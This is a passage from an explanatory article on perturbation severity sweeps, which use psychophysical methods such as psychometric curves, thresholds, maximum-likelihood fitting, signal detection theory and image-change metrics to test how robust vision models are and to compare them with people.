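# Perturbation severity sweeps: testing machine vision with the methods of psychophysics

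## What is a severity sweep, and why use one on machine vision?

In a severity sweep, a tester takes images that an observer can recognise, degrades them in controlled steps, for example by adding more and more noise, and records how often the observer still answers correctly at each step. The observer may be a person or a computer model. Researchers call the change to the image a perturbation and its strength the severity, though many papers use "distortion", "corruption" or "degradation" instead of "perturbation". The method comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of how perception depends on the stimulus. Since about 2016, several groups have applied it to neural networks that recognise objects in photographs.

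When a photograph of a bicycle has a little random speckle added to it, anyone can still name the object, but with enough speckle a person can only guess. A recognition program also goes wrong at some level of speckle, and the question is whether it is the same level. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, ran this experiment with photographs from 16 categories, among them bicycle, dog and keyboard, at eight levels of noise. With no noise, five people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second chose the right category 80.5% of the time, and VGG-16, a well-known network of the period, did so 89.9% of the time, so a test on clean pictures alone would have ranked the network above the people. At a noise setting of 0.1, the people were still right 75.1% of the time, while VGG-16 had fallen to 44.0%. The people's accuracy fell to about that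 level only at a setting of 0.35.

A sweep needs many photographs to measure recognition, though one is enough to explain the idea. Some bicycles are harder to make out than others, and a person who saw the clean picture at the first step will remember it at the sixth. Geirhos and colleagues therefore showed each person every picture only once, at one noise level, with 160 different pictures per level. The result of a sweep is a curve showing the proportion of correct answers at each severity.

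### What psychophysics contributes

Psychophysics began with Gustav Theodor Fechner's attempt to measure sensation in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), he wanted the new science to provide an "exact theory" of how the physical and psychological worlds depend on each other. As the historian of psychology Edwin Boring recounts, Fechner could measure a stimulus but had no obvious way to measure a sensation. He therefore measured sensation indirectly, through sensitivity. An experimenter can find how strong a light or a sound must be before a person notices it, and state the result in the physical units of the stimulus.

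Tests of machines can use Fechner's procedure without settling whether it measured sensation itself. The procedure needs a stimulus that the experimenter controls and a response that the experimenter can count. It requires no knowledge of what happens inside the observer.

Most sweeps follow the method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter chooses a set of stimulus levels in advance and presents each one many times in irregular order. Repetition matters because a person's responses vary near the limit of perception. Someone may hear a faint tone on one trial and miss the same tone on the next. As the stimulus gets stronger, the proportion of positive responses usually rises along an S-shaped curve from near zero to near one. Psychologists call this curve the psychometric function. The threshold is a point on the curve, by a common convention the stimulus level that the person detects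 on half the presentations. The experimenter usually interpolates it between two tested levels.

A severity sweep runs the same procedure in the other direction. The stimulus starts out easy and gets harder, so the curve falls, and the threshold is the severity at which performance drops to a stated level. Geirhos and colleagues set that level at 50% correct and found the threshold by drawing a straight line between the two nearest measurements. The level is a convention here too, and it has to suit the task, since 50% correct is well above chance with 16 categories but no better than guessing with two.

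### The machines under test

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and scores every label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest score. It learns to do this from photographs that people have labelled. The most influential collection of such photographs is ImageNet, whose 2012 edition has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. *PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) traces part of the rise of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) to that year's ImageNet competition, in which a network named AlexNet cut the error rate from 25.8% to 16.4%. The error rate was the share of pictures for which the right label was not among the program's five best guesses.

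AlexNet and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the whole image. Their early layers register local patterns such as edges, and their later layers combine these into larger patterns. The founding studies of machine psychophysics tested only networks of this kind, built between 2012 and 2015. A vision transformer, a design introduced in 2020, cuts the image into patches. Each layer computes a new description of every patch from all the others, so the network can relate distant parts of the image from the first layer. Vision-language models train on images and text together. Some match pictures to written labels, and others answer questions about a picture in words.

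Multimodal language models can take a psychophysical test almost unaltered. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asked them a yes-or-no question about patterns of varying contrast and fineness, ten times for each condition. It then fitted a curve to the proportion of yes answers and took the 50% point as the threshold. A model that tends to answer "yes" would appear more sensitive than it is, just as a person would. This is one reason why most sweeps on object recognition count correct answers instead.

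Outside psychophysics, the usual measure of a vision model is its benchmark accuracy, the proportion of a fixed set of test images that it labels correctly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes model evaluation as a task, a dataset and a metric, from which researchers infer whether the model has some ability. Researchers often dispute this inference, though they seldom dispute how the score was calculated.

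Accuracy has to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from random guessing. Chance was 6.25% in the experiment with 16 categories, and it is 0.1% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Guessing can score slightly higher if some answers are more common than others. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) asked vision-language models to pick an object's name from four options. Random guessing would score 25%, but they calculated that always picking the most frequent object would score 29%.

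### The argument for testing models this way

RichardWebster and colleagues began by imagining a black box that someone claims can recognise objects as well as a person does. Its benchmark scores are superb, and they asked how a good scientist would try to prove the claim false. They compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written instructions, so convincingly that people outside believe he understands them. A network might likewise have learned "instructions" for one dataset without any general ability to recognise objects.

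The comparison with Searle is a loose one. He argued that outward behaviour, however good, could not show understanding, and a sweep is another test of outward behaviour, so a curve would not have persuaded him any more than a score would. But RichardWebster and colleagues wanted to expose a more modest claim. "This model recognises objects as people do" is a claim about performance, so a test of performance can refute it, provided the test includes conditions in which a model unlike people would perform differently from them.

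A benchmark score on photographs from the web does this poorly. It averages over a mixture of conditions, so a severe weakness in a rare condition hardly changes it. And when a model fails, nobody can say with confidence why, because the light, distance, angle and background all differ between pictures and most of them were never recorded. A sweep changes one property and holds the rest constant, so a failure can be attributed to that property. When RichardWebster and colleagues shrank rendered objects to a fifth of their original size, the shape remained clearly visible, yet all five networks they tested dropped to about 60% correct or lower in a task where guessing would score 50%.

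Two years later, Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) made the same argument for robotics in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*. They asked why networks did worse on real robots than published benchmarks had led people to expect. Part of their explanation was that a summary statistic can show that a dataset has been solved when the problem itself has not. They argued that claims of human-level performance should be judged against how people behave across varying conditions. In their example, face detection, people and models had both reached the ceiling of the dataset, so their scores showed no difference. The curves from psychophysical tests showed that people were clearly better.

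The two papers are not fully independent. Walter Scheirer co-wrote both, and the robotics paper's passage on psychophysics largely restates the earlier paper's argument for a new audience. Neither paper proposes abandoning datasets, which models need for training and which remain an easy way to screen them.

A sweep is also better at refuting the claim that a network sees as people do than at confirming it. If a network collapses under noise that people barely notice, the claim is false. If its curve matches the human one, the match is evidence only for that perturbation over that range, and the network may still differ from people under blur or rotation. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that in behavioural tests of AI generally, a high score is evidence only about the range of changes that the tester applied. Claims about people also need data from people. RichardWebster and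 colleagues drew full curves for their networks but tested their 24 human participants at a single setting of each perturbation, with five trials apiece, so they had no human curves. Geirhos and colleagues supplied curves for both a year later, although the human curves came from only five observers.

### Sweeps, fixed perturbations and adversarial attacks

The simplest alternative to a sweep applies one fixed change to the images. In a separate experiment, Geirhos and colleagues converted colour photographs to greyscale and found that accuracy dropped by 4.8% on average for the three networks and by 1.9% for people. This suggests that the networks relied more on colour than people did. But such a test compares only two conditions, colour and grey, so it gives a difference between two scores and no threshold.

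ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark that applies common corruptions such as fog at five levels, lies between the single change and the full sweep. Five levels can work as a short sweep, depending on where they fall. Fauzan and Surya simulated fog with a physical model, in which severity is the distance one can see, and halved that distance seven times, from 250 metres to just under 2. The accuracy of five small vision-language models stayed near its clean value for much of the way and then dropped to chance within a narrow band, with the half-way point between 12 and 16 metres depending on the model. They calculated that the five fog levels of ImageNet-C all fall between 55 and 110 metres, where no model had lost more than five percentage points, so a tester who relied on the benchmark would have concluded that fog has little effect on these models.

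The distances are approximate because a computer estimated the depth in each photograph, and the models tested were small by the standards of 2026, with two to five billion parameters. The result still shows that a sweep must cover the whole range from a clean image to one that nobody could recognise, in steps small enough to show where performance falls. A graded benchmark need not do this. Some recent designs use extreme degradation to make sure they reach the unrecognisable end. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026), for example, uses a schedule for medical images that ends in a completely black picture.

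An adversarial attack searches for the smallest change to a given image that will make a particular model give a wrong answer, often one the attacker has chosen. People may not notice the change. In a sweep, the tester applies noise or blur by a rule fixed in advance, without regard to what would hurt a particular model most, and the change soon becomes easy to see. A sweep therefore measures what typically happens as conditions deteriorate, rather than the worst case that an attack measures. Attackers can also plot accuracy against the permitted size of the change, which produces a curve much like that of a sweep, but each point still comes from a search.

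The difference matters most when people are among the observers. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that there are very limited ways to search for adversarial images that fool a person, so nobody knew how to compare people and networks on equal terms. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that adversarial images can influence human perception too, though subtly. Noise, blur and occlusion make the comparison easier because the tester can show the same pictures to both. Networks can also fail without an attack. Sünderhauf and colleagues observed that, for the networks of their day, plain rotation, scaling and occlusion would "do the job just fine".

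People sometimes describe this as giving a model a "cognitive stress test". The phrase suggests loading a system until it fails. Related work uses similar language: *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sorts changes to written prompts into types of "stress", each with five levels of severity. "Cognitive stress test" is not an established technical term in machine vision, but it has a settled meaning in neuropsychology. *Detecting Cognitive Impairment in African American Older Adults* uses it for a memory test in which a patient learns fifteen words and then a second list from the same categories, which interferes with the first. According to *Digital Migration of the Loewenstein Acevedo Scales for Semantic Interference and Learning*, such tests strain the mechanisms people use to compensate for early decline, so that the first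 signs of dementia may show.

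## How is a sweep run, and how is its curve read?

To run a sweep, a tester first picks one perturbation and a range of severities over which the observer's accuracy falls from near its level on clean images to chance. Most of the severity levels should lie where accuracy is dropping, and a short pilot run will usually show where that is.

The question, the list of possible answers and, for people, the viewing time must also stay the same at every level. The tester then collects answers to many images at each level and calculates the proportion correct.

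That proportion is an estimate, since another set of images would have given a slightly different one. Its standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of images. At 50% correct, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 images and 2.5 with 400. If two models were each tested on a separate set of 100 images, a gap of 3 or 4 points between them at one level could easily be due to chance.

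The last steps are to fit a smooth curve to the proportions and report its threshold, its slope and the uncertainty of both. A fitted curve uses all the levels at once, unlike the straight-line interpolation of Geirhos and colleagues, but it requires assuming the curve's shape.

### Fixed levels and staircases

The method of constant stimuli uses levels fixed in advance, whereas in an adaptive method the observer's earlier answers determine the next level. The simplest adaptive method is the staircase. The tester adds noise after a correct answer and removes some after a wrong one, so the noise soon hovers around the level where the observer is right half the time. For a stricter threshold, the tester can wait for three correct answers in a row before adding noise. The staircase then settles where the observer has a 50% chance of getting three in a row right, which corresponds to about 79%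 accuracy on each answer.

Tan and Pizlo explain in their lecture notes that adaptive methods place most trials close to the threshold and so estimate it more efficiently. This efficiency matters when the observer is a person who gets tired. According to Chopin et al. (2026), more sophisticated methods exist, but many clinical and perception researchers still use simple staircases, fixed levels or ZEST, an adaptive method that updates its estimate of the threshold after each answer.

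A staircase concentrates trials near one target level, so it provides little information about the rest of the curve. Leek, Hanna and Marshall (1992), in *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*, warned that a curve built from such data may be accurate near the target level and poor far from it. Kuss et al. (2005) likewise advise against estimating a whole curve from trials chosen to locate a single point. To learn whether a model starts losing accuracy early or stays accurate until a sudden drop, a tester needs results at the levels a staircase avoids. An image classifier also doesn't tire and can label thousands of images quickly, so there is little benefit in using fewer trials. Using fewer may be worthwhile with a large commercial model whose provider charges for every image.

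### The equation of the curve

A common equation for the curve is

accuracy(s) = g + (1 − g − l)F(s)

where s is the severity. F(s) describes the fall itself and runs from 1 on a clean image towards 0 at extreme severity. The guess rate g is the floor of the curve, the chance level. The lapse rate l is the proportion of errors that remain when the image is easy, so the curve starts at 1 − l, which is the observer's clean accuracy. The quantity 1 − g − l is the height of the drop between the two.

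Several S-shaped functions can serve as F. A usual choice is the Weibull function, which Wichmann and Hill use in *The psychometric function I* in its rising form because their stimuli get easier to see as they get stronger. For performance that falls with severity, one subtracts it from 1, which gives

F(s) = exp(−(s/a)^b)

The parameter a sets the severity around which accuracy falls. At s = a, F has dropped to 0.37 whatever the value of b. The parameter b sets how abruptly accuracy falls. With b near 1, accuracy starts to fall as soon as there is any noise, while with b at 5 it stays near its clean value at first and then drops quickly. The threshold halfway between clean accuracy and chance, where F = 0.5, is at severity a(ln 2)^(1/b).

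### Two models with the same average

The following example is invented. Two models sort pictures into 16 classes, so g = 1/16, and each gets 2% of clean pictures wrong, so l = 0.02. The tester adds noise at five levels from 0.1 to 0.5. Model A has a = 0.30 and b = 5, and model B has a = 0.33 and b = 1.2. The equation then gives these accuracies:

| Noise | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 98% | 98% |
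| 0.1 | 98% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 44% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 24% |
| Average of the five noise levels | 48% | 48% |

A is far better at noise 0.2, and B is far better at 0.4, where A is close to chance. The clean accuracy and the average don't show this difference, so the models look equally robust by those two measures. The curves cross at a noise of about 0.29, so A is the better choice for a camera that rarely produces more noise than that, and B is better for one that often does.

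The average also depends on the levels the tester happened to include. Without the level at 0.5, A would lead by 58% to 53%.

The halfway thresholds are 0.28 for A and 0.24 for B, a modest advantage for A by this measure. The slopes differ more. Around its threshold, A loses accuracy at about 57 percentage points per 0.1 of noise, and B at about 16. When the slopes differ this much, the choice of threshold can decide which model looks better. If the tester defined the threshold as the noise at which accuracy falls to 30%, B would have the higher threshold, at 0.42 compared with 0.32 for A.

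### Absolute and relative thresholds

A threshold of 30% or 50% correct is absolute because it is the same for every observer, while the halfway threshold is relative because it depends on the observer's clean accuracy. A 2026 test of language models, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, uses a different relative threshold. It defines a model's "Collapse Point" as the lowest severity at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's baseline. The test altered 100 school mathematics problems in several ways, for example by adding misspellings or irrelevant sentences.

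The four models were all released in 2024 or 2025, and their scores on the original problems ranged from 72% for Microsoft's small phi4-mini to 98% for OpenAI's o4-mini. With an absolute threshold of 75%, phi4-mini would have failed on the original problems. With a threshold set relative to its own baseline, it withstood added irrelevant sentences through all five levels, while the more capable gpt-4o-mini, with a baseline of 89%, fell below its threshold at the first level. Under misspellings and similar corruption, phi4-mini collapsed at the second level and gpt-4o-mini did not collapse. A relative threshold thus separates a model's fragility from its general ability. Someone deciding whether a system is good enough to use still needs an absolute threshold, because a weak model can be stable.

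The 80% rule has two drawbacks that the halfway threshold avoids. First, it ignores chance. This is harmless for open-ended arithmetic, but in a task with two options, a model with 60% clean accuracy would have a cutoff of 48%, which is below the score expected from guessing. Second, the rule reports one of the tested levels instead of interpolating between them, so a small error in one measurement can move the result by a full level. With about 120 problems per level for irrelevant sentences, the standard error near the cutoff was around 4 points. For the two invented models, interpolating under the 80% rule gives thresholds of 0.23 for A and 0.10 for B. This gap is much wider than under the halfway rule because the 80% cutoff is near the top of the curve, where B's accuracy has already fallen but A's has not.

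### Fitting the curve to data

The example gave a and b, but a tester has only the measured proportions and must estimate a and b from them. Wichmann and Hill (2001) recommend maximum-likelihood fitting, which means choosing the curve under which the observed answers are most probable. Suppose a model got 87 of 100 images right at noise 0.2. Model A's curve predicts 87% at that level and model B's predicts 59%, so the observed result is about 100 million times more probable under A's curve.

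A fitting program does this for all levels together. It maximises the sum

Σ nᵢ [yᵢ log ψᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ψᵢ)]

where nᵢ is the number of images at level i, yᵢ the observed proportion correct and ψᵢ the proportion that the candidate curve predicts.

The second term in the brackets makes the method very sensitive to errors where the curve predicts almost none. Wichmann and Hill give the example of a person detecting visual signals in a task with two options, in six blocks of 50 trials. In the easiest block, the person gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the last one, has to guess and guesses wrong. If the lapse rate is fixed at zero, this one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because the only way to allow for an error at the easy end is to flatten the whole curve. If the lapse rate can vary between 0 and 0.06, the fitted slope is 1.062, almost unchanged.

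In their simulations, programs that fixed the lapse rate at zero underestimated the slope by up to 30%, and the bias was about the same with 960 trials as with 120. Programs that let the lapse rate vary gave essentially unbiased estimates with 480 or more trials. With 120 trials (20 at each of six levels), even these programs were unreliable for some arrangements of the levels.

Wichmann and Hill's limit of 0.06 on the lapse rate rests on experience with trained human observers, and a tester of models should not copy it. People lapse when they stop paying attention, and Wichmann and Hill suggest that an observer with a higher rate needs encouragement or replacing. A network's "lapses" are clean images that it misclassifies, and there may be many. In the noise experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, VGG-16 got about 10% of the clean pictures wrong, so a limit of 6% would have forced its curve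 too high at the clean end. The tester can measure this error rate directly by running the model on many clean images.

The fitted threshold and slope need error margins too. Wichmann and Hill note in *The psychometric function II* that a typical psychophysics data set has four to ten levels with 20 to 100 trials at each, too few for the standard formulas to be trustworthy. They use the bootstrap instead. Assuming the fitted curve is the true one, they simulate the experiment from it perhaps 2,000 times and fit a new curve to each simulated data set. The middle 95% of the thresholds from these new curves is a 95% confidence interval.

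The width of that interval depends on both the slope and the number of trials. An error of 5 percentage points near the halfway point would shift the threshold by about 0.01 on model A's steep curve and by about 0.03 on model B's shallow one. Since the two thresholds differ by only 0.04, 100 images per level might not be enough to tell which is higher.

Before relying on any of these numbers, the tester should check that the curve fits the data. Wichmann and Hill do this by comparing the mismatch between the data and the curve with the mismatch in simulated data. A poor fit can mean that F has the wrong shape, that successive answers influence one another, or that a person learned or tired during the session. A classifier with fixed parameters doesn't learn or tire during a test, so if a machine's curve fits poorly, the tester should check the shape of F first.

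### When the observer gives the same answer every time

A person's answers to the same faint stimulus vary, which psychophysicists attribute to noise inside the observer. This variation is why a psychometric function for a single stimulus makes sense. Most image classifiers are deterministic, so the same pixels always produce the same answer. For a single image at a single severity, such a model's accuracy is either 0% or 100%.

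The spread in a machine's curve therefore comes from differences between images. When model A scores 40% at noise 0.3, it would recognise the same 40% of the images if the tester ran them again. The tester needs more images, not more repeats, to make the score more precise. With 100 images, the standard error at 50% correct is 5 points, even if the tester shows each image ten times and collects 1,000 answers.

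Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, built their experiments around this property. They gave vision-language models simple choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. For each strength of evidence, they generated many images that differed only in irrelevant details, such as the noise pattern and the shapes' positions. As the strength of evidence changed, the proportion of each answer from Qwen 2.5 7B, a model released in 2025, followed a smooth S-shaped curve. Among images with equally strong evidence, the model was more often correct when the gap between its internal scores for the two answers was larger, much as people are more often right when they are confident. In these tasks, variation between images therefore had an effect similar to that of internal noise in a person. The full pattern did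 not appear in complex visual reasoning, where the strength of the evidence is harder to specify.

Some models vary from one run to the next. Many language models pick their words partly at random, and users cannot always switch this off. For example, o4-mini has no setting to do so. When testing such a model, the tester should run the same image several times, as well as using many images, to measure both the variation between runs and the variation between images.

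Because a model is deterministic, testing it can also reveal reversals on single images that the group curve hides. As severity rises, a model may get an image right at noise 0.1, wrong at 0.2, right again at 0.3 and wrong from then on. This can happen because the correct label's score need not fall steadily relative to its rivals' scores. It can also happen if the tester draws a new random noise pattern at each level, since a weaker pattern may hide a crucial detail that a stronger one leaves visible. The tester can remove this second cause by drawing one pattern per image and changing only its strength.

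An image that the model gets wrong at one severity and right at a higher one has no single threshold. Using the severity of the first failure would make the model look more fragile than it is, since it recognises the image again at the next level. A staircase run on one image with a deterministic model would be worse, because it would end up moving back and forth across one boundary between right and wrong and miss the others. The proportion correct over many images is still meaningful, but a smooth curve does not prove that the images recognised at one severity are a subset of those recognised at a milder one. The tester has to keep the answers for each image to check this.

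Keeping the answers for each image at every level helps with the error margins. Unlike a person, a classifier retains nothing between images, so the tester can use the same set at every level. The results at neighbouring levels then tend to rise and fall together, which the usual bootstrap doesn't account for. The tester can account for this by drawing whole images at random, each with its answers at every level, and refitting the curve each time.

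### Yes-or-no answers

When an observer is asked "Is there a dog in this picture?", the proportion of yes answers depends on both how well it can tell pictures with dogs from pictures without and how readily it says yes. An observer that always said yes would find every dog, even if it could not tell the pictures apart. Signal detection theory separates these two factors, and Treutwein (1995) credits its adoption in psychophysics with fixing weaknesses in the classical methods.

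The theory assumes that each picture gives the observer some amount of evidence for a dog, which varies from picture to picture and is higher on average when a dog is there. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. A yes to a picture with a dog is a hit, and a yes to a picture without one is a false alarm. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, stays the same, and this distance is the sensitivity:

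d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

An observer with 80% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. A second observer, with 95% hits and 32% false alarms, has a d′ of 1.64 − (−0.47), also about 2.1. The second observer would seem much better if we counted only hits, and slightly worse if we used the proportion correct on equal numbers of both kinds of picture (81.5% against 85%). According to signal detection theory, the two can tell the pictures apart equally well, but the second is readier to say yes.

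A sweep with yes-or-no answers therefore needs pictures without the object, perturbed in the same way at every severity, because noise may change how readily an observer says yes as well as how sensitive it is. The same caution applies to tests that estimate contrast thresholds from a vision-language model's yes answers. The formula assumes that the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread in both kinds of picture, and it fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite.

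Forced choices reduce the problem but don't remove it. Kumaran and colleagues asked about the sizes of an upper and a lower circle in one of their tasks. When the evidence favoured neither answer, an unbiased observer would have chosen "below" half the time. According to the fitted curve, Qwen would have chosen it about 12.5% of the time.

### PsyPhy, a complete example

RichardWebster and colleagues built PsyPhy, a framework for running such experiments on networks. For full control over the stimulus, they used computer graphics alongside photographs. They rendered 40 three-dimensional models of objects that correspond to ImageNet classes, each from 100,000 random angles and distances, for a total of four million pictures.

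From these, RichardWebster and colleagues selected a starting picture for each object and each network. People recognise an object most easily from certain angles, and psychologists usually start an experiment from such a view. Nobody knew whether the same angles were easiest for networks, so the researchers used each network's "preferred view", the picture for which it gave the correct label the highest score. For the photographs, they did the same within each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, choosing from the networks' training images to give every network the best possible start.

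Next they applied blur, occlusion, speckle noise and changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness to both the photographs and the rendered objects. The graphics engine could also rotate the objects about three axes and change their size. Each perturbation had 200 levels, with the finest steps near the preferred view. The study came to about nine million evaluations of photographs and 683,000 of rendered images.

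The networks did two tasks. In the matching task, the network was given a perturbed picture and two clean ones, one of which showed the same object. A classifier has no built-in way to make this choice, so the framework compared the network's internal description of the perturbed picture with its descriptions of the clean pictures and chose the clean picture with the more similar description. In the classification task, the network had to pick the right label out of 1,000.

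RichardWebster and colleagues call the resulting curves "item-response curves". They replaced each point with the average over a window of 15 neighbouring levels instead of fitting an equation. This requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it provides no slope parameter or lapse rate. Each point for the rendered objects is based on 40 pictures, one per object, and smoothing cannot make up for having so few objects because the neighbouring levels show the same 40.

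They also assumed that a perturbation can never raise a network's score, since the preferred view is already the best. But it is only the best of the pictures they searched, and a slightly sharper or brighter version might score higher.

The five networks were AlexNet, its close relative CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. In the matching task, the networks were very stable only under rotation and changes in contrast and sharpness. Accuracy fell below 80% under the other perturbations, and blur was especially damaging. Classification was much harder. One rotation caused only moderate dips in matching accuracy but pushed classification accuracy below 20% in places. A network's internal description of an object could therefore still be good enough for matching after a change that made the network mislabel the object.

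Some curves were lopsided. Raising the contrast of a photograph quickly hurt classification, but lowering it did little harm until almost no contrast was left. RichardWebster and colleagues inferred that self-driving cars with such networks should see well in the dark. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because it lowered the contrast of clean digital images, while a real camera at night also produces noise and motion blur.

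All five networks showed the same trends, even though VGG-19 has more layers than VGG-16. RichardWebster and colleagues concluded from this that training data influence a model's behaviour more than its design does. The finding fits that explanation, but they never varied the training data, and the five designs were similar by later standards. Testing the claim would require training the same design on different data, and very different designs on the same data.

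The researchers tested how much the curves depended on a network's exact state by randomly switching off half the units in two layers of AlexNet and repeating the classification sweeps with five random settings. Most runs produced curves of similar shape. Two runs could still differ by up to 16.5 percentage points at the same place on the curve, and the largest difference was over 10 percentage points in more than half the cases, so small gaps between networks in these plots are weak evidence that the networks differ.

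Human participants saw each perturbed picture for a twentieth of a second and then had unlimited time to answer. Human and network performance were roughly consistent in only two of eleven experiments. People did better in most of the others, but they did worse than the networks when contrast was lowered and when brightness was raised. With raised brightness, they did about 9% worse than VGG-19.

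Besides the lack of human curves, two features of the design make these differences hard to interpret. In the classification task, people chose among three labels and the networks among 1,000, so chance was 33% for people and 0.1% for the networks. The pictures were also VGG-16's preferred views, which may have been odd angles for a person. The large failures are more convincing, particularly in the matching task, where people and networks had the same two options.

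To compare perturbations, RichardWebster and colleagues calculated the area under each curve, scaled so that perfect performance equals 1. This method requires no assumption about the curve's shape, but they warn that for a perturbation with no natural maximum, such as blur, the area depends on where the tester stops.

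## How can the severity of different perturbations be compared?

Perturbations are measured in different units. In *SnapBench*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested programs that search a picture collection for the object in a phone photograph, and they degraded the photographs in 15 ways at three levels each. At level 2, they rotated a photograph by 45 degrees, compressed it to a JPEG quality of 18 or cropped it to 65% of its content. No formula converts degrees into JPEG quality, so two changes at the same level are not necessarily equally severe. If a program performs better on the rotated photographs than on the compressed ones, the reason may be that the testers chose a mild rotation.

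Comparing severity is rarely a problem within a single perturbation, because the levels can be ordered by, for example, the amount of noise. The problem appears when someone compares two perturbations or averages over several. As with the invented models A and B, an average over levels depends on which levels the tester picked. An average over perturbations also depends on how severe the tester made each perturbation relative to the others. A tester who sets the blur levels high and the noise levels low has in effect given blur more weight.

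### ImageNet-C and a reference model

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019. They applied 15 perturbations to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each at five levels whose settings they chose by hand. Some of the 15 were much harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, the network from 2012. For a model f and a perturbation c, the corruption error is

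CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

where E is the proportion of images that the network gets wrong at level s, and both sums run over the five levels. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 perturbations. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate gives more weight to errors on the corruptions that AlexNet handled well. In a made-up example, AlexNet gets 85% of images wrong under noise and 75% under blur. Model X gets 40% wrong under noise and 60% under blur, and model Y the reverse, so both average 50%. X then has corruption errors of 47% and 80%, with a mean of 64%, while Y has 71% and 53%, with a mean of 62%. Y has the lower mean only because AlexNet was better at blur than at noise, and X would have the lower mean if the reference network had the opposite weakness.

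Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object to this division on principle because, in their view, it replaces one arbitrary scale with another that reflects the quirks of a single architecture. The division also doesn't change the severity levels. If all five levels of a perturbation are mild, both sums describe mild images, and the score doesn't show this. mCE still works as a fixed convention for comparing new models with old ones, provided nobody reads it as a measure of general robustness.

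### Measuring the change in the image

Severity can also come from the pictures alone, by comparing each perturbed image with its original. The oldest of the common measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here 255 is the largest value a pixel can take in an ordinary image file, and MSE is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two images. A lower PSNR means a larger change, and a fall of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS, a newer measure, passes both images through a trained neural network and calculates the distance between the network's internal representations of them, which is 0 for identical images.

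Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, calculated all three for photographs from COCO, a standard collection for testing object detectors. They covered 59 perturbations from three sources, at five levels each. For perturbations in the style of ImageNet-C, their measurements include these:

| Perturbation | PSNR at level 3 (dB) | LPIPS at level 1 | LPIPS at level 3 | LPIPS at level 5 |
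|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Defocus blur | 22.2 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Colour saturation | 22.9 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Elastic distortion | 18.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Measured by LPIPS, the weakest noise changes a picture slightly more than fog at level 3, and the strongest JPEG compression changes it about as much as defocus blur at level 3. For two of the perturbations, the levels are not in order of strength. Elastic distortion, which warps the image, is twice as strong at level 1 as at level 3. A curve of its accuracy against level would dip and recover, and a reader might mistake the recovery for a property of the model.

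The same name can also cover different operations. Becker and colleagues compared the Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C with one from image-quality research, where designers space the levels by how people judge the picture. At level 3, the ImageNet-C blur gave a PSNR of 22.9 and the image-quality blur gave 27.4. At level 1, the image-quality blur left the picture unchanged.

A table like this is useful partly because it exposes measurements that should be treated with caution. The mildest ImageNet-C blur and the third level of the other blur have almost the same PSNR (27.5 and 27.4) and similar LPIPS (0.17 and 0.16), yet their distance from perfect SSIM is 0.003 for one and 0.081 for the other. Blurs this similar on two measures should not differ by a factor of 27 on the third, so the SSIM figures may not be comparable between sources. In the image-quality set, impulse noise shows no measurable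 change at any of its five levels, which suggests that the code did not apply the noise, rather than that the noise was very mild.

Even when calculated correctly, the measures disagree about which change is larger. At level 3, fog changes the image more than noise does according to PSNR, but less according to LPIPS. Fog lightens large areas, which changes many pixel values substantially but leaves most outlines in place. PSNR doesn't distinguish changes that hide the object from changes that don't. A black square over a dog's head alters few pixels but may make the dog unrecognisable, while brightening the whole image alters every pixel and does little harm. Becker and colleagues therefore present their figures as descriptions of the image and warn against using them as a measure of task difficulty. LPIPS is also less neutral because it depends on a trained network, commonly AlexNet or VGG,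 which reintroduces a reference model.

### A continuous scale of visible change

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured severity separately for every picture instead of using fixed levels. The same setting can have opposite effects on different pictures. For example, brightening makes objects harder to see in a photograph that is already bright and easier to see in a dark one.

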